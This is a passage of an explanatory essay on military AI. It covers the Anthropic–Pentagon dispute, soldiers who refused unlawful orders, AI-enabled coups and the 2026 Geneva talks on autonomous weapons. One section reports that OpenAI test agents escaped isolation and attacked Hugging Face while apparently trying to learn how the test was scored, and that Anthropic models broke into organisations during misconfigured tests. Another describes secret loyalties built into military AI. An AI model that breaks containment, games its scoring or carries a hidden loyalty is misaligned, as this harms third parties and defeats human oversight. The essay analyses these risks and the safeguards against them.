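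On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court. The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the petition was still undecided two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

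In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that in September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October. The ruling does not stop other agencies from using Claude.

### Who may rule out a lawful mission

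Anthropic's main argument about weapons is that its models are not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and not from doubt about how the Pentagon runs its operations. A developer may have seen its model fail in ways that a customer has not. A developer also usually gains by exaggerating what its products can do, so a warning that loses it a contract deserves some weight, although a reputation for caution can attract other customers. The later tests in which a Claude model repeatedly marked the school in Minab as a military target support the warning.

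However, the reliability a model needs depends on the task, and Anthropic's ban made no exception for easy cases, such as warships in an empty sea. The Pentagon also tests each model before using it, and knows better than Anthropic what it would use instead.

The Pentagon's best argument would apply even if the models were perfect. Voters can remove a government that fights badly, but not a company's directors. If every supplier could rule out lawful missions, a commander would have to check dozens of contracts before acting, and an unelected firm could decide how a war is fought. Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called them in real time. But an officer facing an incoming missile cannot wait for a company's answer.

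Katsas had a similar worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), a statement from a think tank that supports the Pentagon, Thayer says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that such a supplier creates.

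These are good reasons to buy a different model but weaker reasons to call Anthropic a security risk, because the Pentagon knew about both restrictions when it signed the 2025 agreement. The Pentagon also seems to accept similar limits from a competitor. OpenAI says its contracts with the Pentagon allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). How much that clause restrains the Pentagon depends on who interprets it. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's announced safeguards "safety theater".

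The two sides also dispute how much Anthropic had forbidden. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management. But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), which is no friendlier to the company, says Anthropic had allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development.

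The ban on autonomous weapons was a promise by the customer, and Lin found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it. If an officer had broken the contract and connected Claude to a gun, the contract would not have stopped the gun from firing. Claude's training might have led it to decline, or might not. A company's refusal to sell a model for some purpose is therefore different from a machine's refusal to carry out an order, although Anthropic can attempt both because it writes the terms and trains the model.

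### Soldiers who refused, and soldiers who did not

Customary law requires every combatant to disobey a clearly unlawful order. American military law lets an accused soldier plead that he was following orders, unless he knew that the order was unlawful or any person of ordinary sense would have known. A soldier generally has no right to refuse a lawful order, even if he thinks his weapon is unreliable. Anthropic refused uses that might well have been lawful, but a private company may normally do that.

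On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. When Lieutenant William Calley told Robert Maples to turn his machine gun on a group of them, Maples refused. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who saw the killing from the air, landed between the soldiers and some fleeing villagers. He told his crew to shoot the Americans if they opened fire on the villagers, and called in other helicopters to fly the villagers out.

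Many others obeyed, or watched and did nothing. The army convicted only Calley, who served a little over three years, mostly under house arrest. Thompson received death threats, and the army waited 30 years to give him a medal for protecting the villagers.

Other cases suggest that refusal is uncommon even when it is safe. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his men to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in Poland, but offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning found in "Ordinary Men" (1992) that only about a dozen of some 500 men accepted at once. More dropped out after the shooting began, but most of the battalion went on killing.

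People given the same order do not all react the same way. In October 1956 an Israeli border police commander told his officers to shoot any Arab villagers who broke a new curfew, including those coming home from work who had not heard about it. His men killed nearly 50 people in the village of Kafr Qasim, but most officers in the neighbouring villages let the workers go home. An Israeli court later convicted several of the men who had obeyed, and said that such an order is so plainly illegal that a black flag flies over it.

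If the police in all those villages had been robots with identical software, they would probably all have fired or all have held fire, just as a single fault can cause the same error in a thousand guns. This uniformity could help the villagers, because a well-designed refusal would be in every copy, and a machine has no career to lose or comrades to disappoint. But one person with access to the software could remove the refusal from every copy, whereas a commander who wants obedient men has to persuade or frighten them.

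Thompson worked out what was happening, decided that his own side was in the wrong and threatened to fire on it. Refusing to take part would not have been enough, because no one had ordered him to kill the villagers and the soldiers would have gone on shooting without him. Hardly any army would buy a robot that might do the same, since it might shoot at its own soldiers by mistake. Designers are more likely to give a machine the narrower ability that Maples showed, to hold fire when given a clearly unlawful order.

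Even that is difficult, because clearly unlawful orders are presumably a small fraction of all orders. Suppose an army gives its machines 10,000 lawful orders and 10 unlawful ones. The machines refuse 95 percent of the unlawful orders but also, by mistake, 1 percent of the lawful ones. They will refuse about 110 orders, 100 of them lawful. Commanders who find that more than nine in ten refusals are mistakes will soon want a way to override them, and will probably override the correct refusals too.

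A machine that refuses an order could instead send it to a second officer outside the first one's chain of command, who could confirm or cancel it. The delay would matter little on a quiet road but would be too long for a Patriot crew with one minute to decide. Designers could also limit refusals to a few flagrant cases, such as firing on people the machine can tell are unarmed prisoners. That would reduce the false alarms, but it would miss illegal orders that look ordinary, such as an order to bomb a school that the machine's map shows as a barracks.

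### Whether armed machines make a coup easier

Refusal matters to more people than the victims of a particular order. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to threaten or shoot opponents, and officials have to keep the state running. Any of them may refuse, and the leaders cannot be sure beforehand how many will. If machines could do this work, a small group that controlled them would need far fewer helpers.

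They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might openly insist that military AI obey him personally. Someone who helps build the systems might give them a secret loyalty that others fail to detect. Or a few people, perhaps at one company, might have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

Soldiers' refusal to obey orders is a safeguard that works only some of the time, and an army of machines would remove it. Such refusals have sometimes stopped a coup. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days. But in May 1989, when the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, the government replaced and later imprisoned him. In June his troops, under other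 commanders, were among those who killed at least hundreds of people in the city.

Soldiers are also a threat to governments, since most military coups begin with officers who disobey their government. A machine that took orders only through the lawful chain of command would be of little use to a rebellious colonel. Rulers would still depend on people to repair, refuel and rearm the machines. Those people could go on strike, but there would be fewer of them than there are soldiers now, a ruler could choose them for their loyalty, and they would not have to see the people they were helping to kill.

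People usually reply that engineers could build the machines to obey the law. Davidson and colleagues recommend something like this, along with independent checks for hidden loyalties. But in many coups both sides claim to be the lawful government. Software cannot settle a disputed election, and a president who wants to stay in office illegally will usually have a lawyer who argues that doing so is legal. A simpler rule might work better, such as having the machines refuse to operate inside the country unless both the government and the legislature had authorised it.

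Any such rule offers little protection if one official can install new software, because he can delete the rule before a coup. An army could require several institutions to approve each change, much as American nuclear forces require at least two people to carry out a launch. It would also need outside testers to confirm that the installed software is the approved version. These safeguards are possible, but an army would have to set them up before machines had replaced most of its soldiers, because afterwards few people would be able to insist on them.

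Under the ruling against Anthropic, the government could perhaps treat a supplier as a risk for building drones that refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, if training a model to decline tasks counts as manipulating it. The government would still have to show that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security, and no court has considered such a case. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a law that requires drones to refuse such orders, which would also answer the Pentagon's complaint that companies were making these decisions.

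But the coup argument also supports some of the Pentagon's distrust. A company whose models ran much of an army would be well placed to build a secret loyalty into them. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and the company stated its two restrictions openly. Even so, a government should not have to rely on any supplier's good character. The best protection is thorough testing by people who work for neither the company nor the officials who would give the orders.

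### When a machine does what nobody ordered

Machines designed to obey could still act without orders. In 2007, for example, an anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise in South Africa and killed nine soldiers. The army blamed a mechanical fault.

AI systems can also depart from their orders while pursuing a goal. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that a group of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had probably attacked the computer systems of the company Hugging Face in July. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined it and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests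 that were set up incorrectly, Anadolu Agency reported.

The agents attacked Hugging Face while pursuing their goal far beyond the limits that OpenAI had intended. Nobody had ordered the attack, but the agents were not rebelling. Similarly, an armed robot rewarded for keeping a road clear might start shooting people in the fields before they reached the road. Soldiers also exceed their orders, sometimes terribly, but it would be remarkable for more than half of a force of 1,200 to join an unauthorised attack within three days.

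OpenAI had to answer for the attack. It traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI then published a report and paused some of its training for two weeks. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. There was no responsibility gap, because people had decided how to run the test and how well to contain the agents.

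Making machines obey more strictly could prevent unordered attacks, but a machine that never questions an order is also the most useful kind to someone planning a massacre or a coup. Both dangers are easier to prevent together if a machine may stop on its own initiative but do nothing else without orders. It could then refuse an order to shoot prisoners, but it could not choose a new target. This rule would suit a gun on a road, where holding fire seldom makes things worse for anyone but the army that owns the gun. It would suit air defence much less well, because a Patriot that wrongly holds fire may let a missile reach the people it is meant to protect.

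## The 2026 Geneva conference: which rules would apply only to machines

No treaty specifies whether an army may let a machine choose whom to kill, which is partly why Anthropic and the Pentagon had a contract dispute over it. Governments have discussed the question in Geneva since 2014. On 21 November 2026, after a week-long conference that many of them had hoped would start treaty negotiations, they gave themselves until 2028 to work out a set of rules and decide whether to make them binding.

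### A week of talks

The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a new protocol. The convention last banned a whole type of weapon in 1995, and a 2003 protocol covers clearing up unexploded munitions. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian's report, says the convention has produced no new law on weapons for 30 years, which overlooks the 2003 protocol.

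Most governments wanted to go faster. In October, 163 states backed a non-binding resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, Anews reports. The vote took place in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The other 30 UN members voted against the resolution, abstained or did not vote.

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a rule book, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026). They wanted a binding treaty within a year. NPR reports that Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States then suggested five years of talks on optional guidelines. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for a text that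 everyone could accept. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the other states that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one.

Under the compromise reached at about 4:30 on Saturday morning, a group of governmental experts is "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, according to wording that Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) takes from The Guardian. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and it will cover how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with "other possible measures". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports the conference president's statement that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate".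 In 2028 the experts are to recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

The new mandate is a small step forward because it covers the instrument itself, while the previous one covered only "elements of an instrument". But a state that opposes a binding treaty can block it among the experts and again when the members consider the experts' recommendation.

Supporters could instead go to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did this in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia would almost certainly stay out.

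### The experts' text, rule by rule

The experts already have a report to start from, which they adopted by consensus on 4 September after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it at a preparatory meeting recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The July draft, which the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) discusses paragraph by paragraph, is therefore only a guide to the adopted text.

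The definition covers only machines, specifically weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening in those tasks. On the last day, In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", according to a UN transcript. The group had considered but rejected defining these weapons by their purpose or main function. In den Bosch classed a weapon as autonomous if its users name only a category of target, such as tanks, but not if they have picked out a particular formation themselves. The Pentagon makes nearly the same distinction.

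The main rule in the July draft forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. This rule already applies to soldiers, who may not, for example, fire a mortar into a town without knowing where the shells will land. The Red Cross describes the paragraph as a way to apply the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. The rule would probably restrict machines more in practice, since a weapon that searches an area for hours can do many more things nobody foresaw.

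The text then requires human judgement and control. This rule has no exact counterpart for a soldier with a rifle, because he supplies his own judgement. His commander does, however, have a duty to control him.

The rules for machines and soldiers would differ most on what each may attack. Earlier drafts allowed autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A soldier may also attack objects that are military only because of their current use, such as a civilian bus full of troops. The July draft dropped the limit on machines, and the Red Cross asked for it back because such a bus might be carrying civilians again by the time the machine strikes. Since 2021 the Red Cross has also wanted limits on how long an autonomous weapon may operate, over what area and on what scale. The laws of war set no such limits for soldiers. A soldier's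 orders may give him a sector and a shift, but he may lawfully shoot at an enemy fighter wherever and whenever he meets one.

Only some of the testing rules would be new. The text includes a legal review of these weapons, but a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already requires its members to review every new weapon, rifles included. The July draft added tests in realistic and varied conditions, reliable identification of targets, and systems whose workings people can trace and explain. Armies train soldiers and sometimes reject them, but nobody has to show that a recruit's decisions are predictable before giving him a gun. It is less clear how binding these rules would be. The March draft described such measures as "in addition to" states' legal obligations, and in *Box IV* (2026) Stop Killer Robots asked for those words to be removed so that the measures would become obligations too.

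Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) notes that the March draft's accountability provision ruled out transferring responsibility to machines and referred to a "chain of human command and control". The provision mostly prevents commanders from blaming the machine, since they already answer for the weapons they use, apart from the gaps in criminal law that the debate over Sparrow's robot exposed.

Even this list may overstate what the states accepted. On the last day, Türkiye declared that the paragraphs containing "must" only restate existing obligations, and that it did not regard all of them as settled customary law. If other governments read the text the same way, very little in it is new.

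### Judgement or control

For years the central phrase in these talks was "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced it in 2013. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude cases where a person presses a button whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding what he is attacking.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018). They set two conditions. The machine's behaviour must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who use it. For example, a gun must stop firing when a man surrenders. At least one person involved must also understand what the machine can do and recognise that they will answer for it. On this account, a stop key is little evidence of control. The Patriot crew in Kuwait could have held their fire, but nobody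 had taught them where the software tended to fail. A naval officer who lays homing torpedoes in an area closed to shipping may have more control, even though the torpedoes select which ship to attack and when.

States dispute the phrase because it determines which weapons they may keep. The United States objects to "control" and prefers "judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that, in American policy, human judgement over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon, but does require people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. A commander who switches a Patriot to automatic mode because a dozen missiles are approaching has used his judgement, but has little control afterwards. A strict rule about control might forbid this, while a rule about judgement alone might also allow an officer to launch a swarm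 of drones and then stop supervising it.

In March the American delegation reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care", which other delegations found too weak. The draft at that session used "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). The September text keeps both "judgment" and "control". Türkiye said that neither term creates a new legal standard or requires constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

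The adjective probably matters less than the details, because without them a government can call almost any arrangement control. The July draft listed four practical measures under this heading, and the Red Cross urged states to keep them. A rule that gave a supervisor enough time, an independent source of information and a working way to stop the attack would protect people whatever it was called.

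### What the two sides want

The Red Cross asks for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough and another on those aimed at people. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons. Its proposed wording for the second ban covers any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

It gives three practical reasons, besides the moral one that the argument from dignity tries to capture. First, it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Second, police forces might adopt them, although police may use force only as a last resort. Third, armed groups and criminals might obtain or modify them. Software that was good at recognising surrender would weaken the first reason but not the other two, because a more reliable machine for killing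 people is also more attractive to a police force or a gang.

Oddly, the ban would let a robot destroy a tank with four men inside but not shoot one of them after he climbed out with his rifle. This distinction makes sense only as a way to reduce mistakes, since software is much less likely to mistake a bus for a tank than a farmer for a fighter. Like the argument from dignity, the ban could also favour shelling a road over guarding it with a machine that spares people who surrender. The Red Cross could reply that armies will seldom have a machine that good, and that an exception for good machines would let every army claim to have one.

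Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch (2026) and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots jointly called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. They fear unlawful killings, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability. Human Rights Watch has argued elsewhere that machines cannot read subtle human behaviour, weigh proportionality or calm a person down so that nobody has to shoot. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' draft.

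The United States thinks the existing laws of war are enough, partly because the danger may lie in how people use a weapon rather than in the type of weapon. It also worries about definitions that cover equipment its forces depend on. In a submission to the UN, it says its own definition is meant to describe systems such as Aegis and the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, and that armed forces have used these for decades "without controversy". That claim is open to dispute for Aegis, because the Vincennes, a ship equipped with it, shot down the passenger plane Flight 655, although the crew made the decision to fire.

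American policy adds its own rules in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023 text, annotated in Scharre 2023). Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator. These rules are stricter than the general laws of war, and the limits on time and area resemble what the Red Cross wants. But the directive doesn't ban targeting people, and no other country can enforce it. Some defensive weapons skip the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need. The president ordered an update in June 2026, due by the end of September, so some of these rules may have changed.

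Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that international law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said these weapons could reduce harm, as Arkin also argues. It accepts that people must control them but wants each state to decide how. A rule on those terms would be close to useless, because each government would judge its own compliance.

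The Guardian reported that Ukraine was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Its position is more surprising than Austria's support, since Ukraine's army is short of soldiers and its drones have to operate despite jamming. How much a protocol would restrict Ukraine depends on the wording. The experts' definition would probably not cover a drone that finishes its attack on a target its pilot has marked. The Red Cross's ban would forbid a drone that flies to a trench and looks for soldiers by itself, which the technology seems to be moving toward. Ukraine would also have to consider whether Russia was obeying the same rule and how anyone could verify that.

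### Why inspectors cannot tell by looking

In a statement to the Geneva talks, the United States (2020) described a missile that can recognise tanks. If an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If he sends the same missile to circle over an area until it finds a tank, it is autonomous. The missile's parts are the same in both cases, so an inspector could not tell the two apart by examining them.

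An army could also show inspectors a remote-controlled machine gun and, later that day, install software that fires it without a human operator. Reading the software would help only if inspectors knew it was the version used in battle, and few armies would let them read it. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the September report requires states to share source code or training data.

Defining weapons by capability solves part of this problem. Inspectors would only have to prove that a weapon had an autonomous mode, not that the mode was switched on. But a few megabytes of software and a $100 module can quickly add such a mode to a drone that lacks one.

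### Mines and blinding lasers

The ban on anti-personnel mines is the closest precedent. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 prohibits mines designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and the Red Cross has borrowed those words for its proposal on robots. The treaty also had to deal with the Claymore, a small box that sprays steel balls, which is lawful if a soldier sets it off by hand but unlawful if he attaches a tripwire. Inspectors who find a Claymore in a store cannot tell how soldiers will use it. The treaty has worked anyway, at least for a long time, because most banned mines can only be set off by their victims. States can count these mines, report them each year and destroy them, and any left in the ground are evidence of a violation.

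Campaigners and friendly governments made the Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, after talks there, which required consensus, had produced only restrictions. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left because they fear a Russian invasion, and Zelensky signed a decree to take Ukraine out in June 2025. A ban on autonomous weapons could also lose members when they fear an invasion, which is when the ban would matter most.

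The convention succeeded with blinding lasers. Its members banned them in 1995, before any army had put them into wide use, and the major powers accepted the ban. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so an army may still use lasers to guide bombs. The ban has no inspectors, yet nobody is known to have blinded enemy troops on a large scale since. But armies could easily give up these lasers because they had plenty of other ways to stop a soldier. An army that gave up autonomy could lose most of its drones to jammers, so armies would be much more tempted to break a ban that relies on trust.

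### Checking what happened afterwards

Inspectors may learn more from records of a weapon's use than from examining the weapon in storage. In "Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention" (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a record of each attack, including what the operator saw and the command he gave. The army would compute a short code from each record and deposit the code with an international body. Any later change to the record would change its code. The army could keep its records secret and release one only when investigators had reason to ask about that attack.

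Random checks could make cheating risky. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, 20 of them without a human decision, and investigators examine 100 records chosen at random. They have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. This assumes the army kept honest records of all 1,000. A dishonest army would leave the 20 out, so investigators would have to compare its list with satellite pictures, wreckage and reports from the people under attack.

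Records can show that an operator pressed a key but not that he exercised judgement. They would at least show how long he took. A log full of 20-second approvals would have settled one of the arguments about Lavender.

Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggest in "Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control" (2022) that states could also regulate what outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's physical features or behavior. For instance, a treaty could forbid armed robots in places where no operator could have a working link to them. If investigators found one shooting people in a valley where radio signals were heavily jammed, they would have evidence of a violation, whatever its owner said about the software.

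Captured weapons can also provide evidence. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a V2U, the Russian drone that comes closest to carrying out a whole strike alone, and published details of the onboard computer it uses to find targets. Those details are good evidence of what the drone can do, which is what matters under the experts' definition. They do not show whether a person chose the target on a particular flight, and the side that captures a drone has its own reasons for accusing the enemy.
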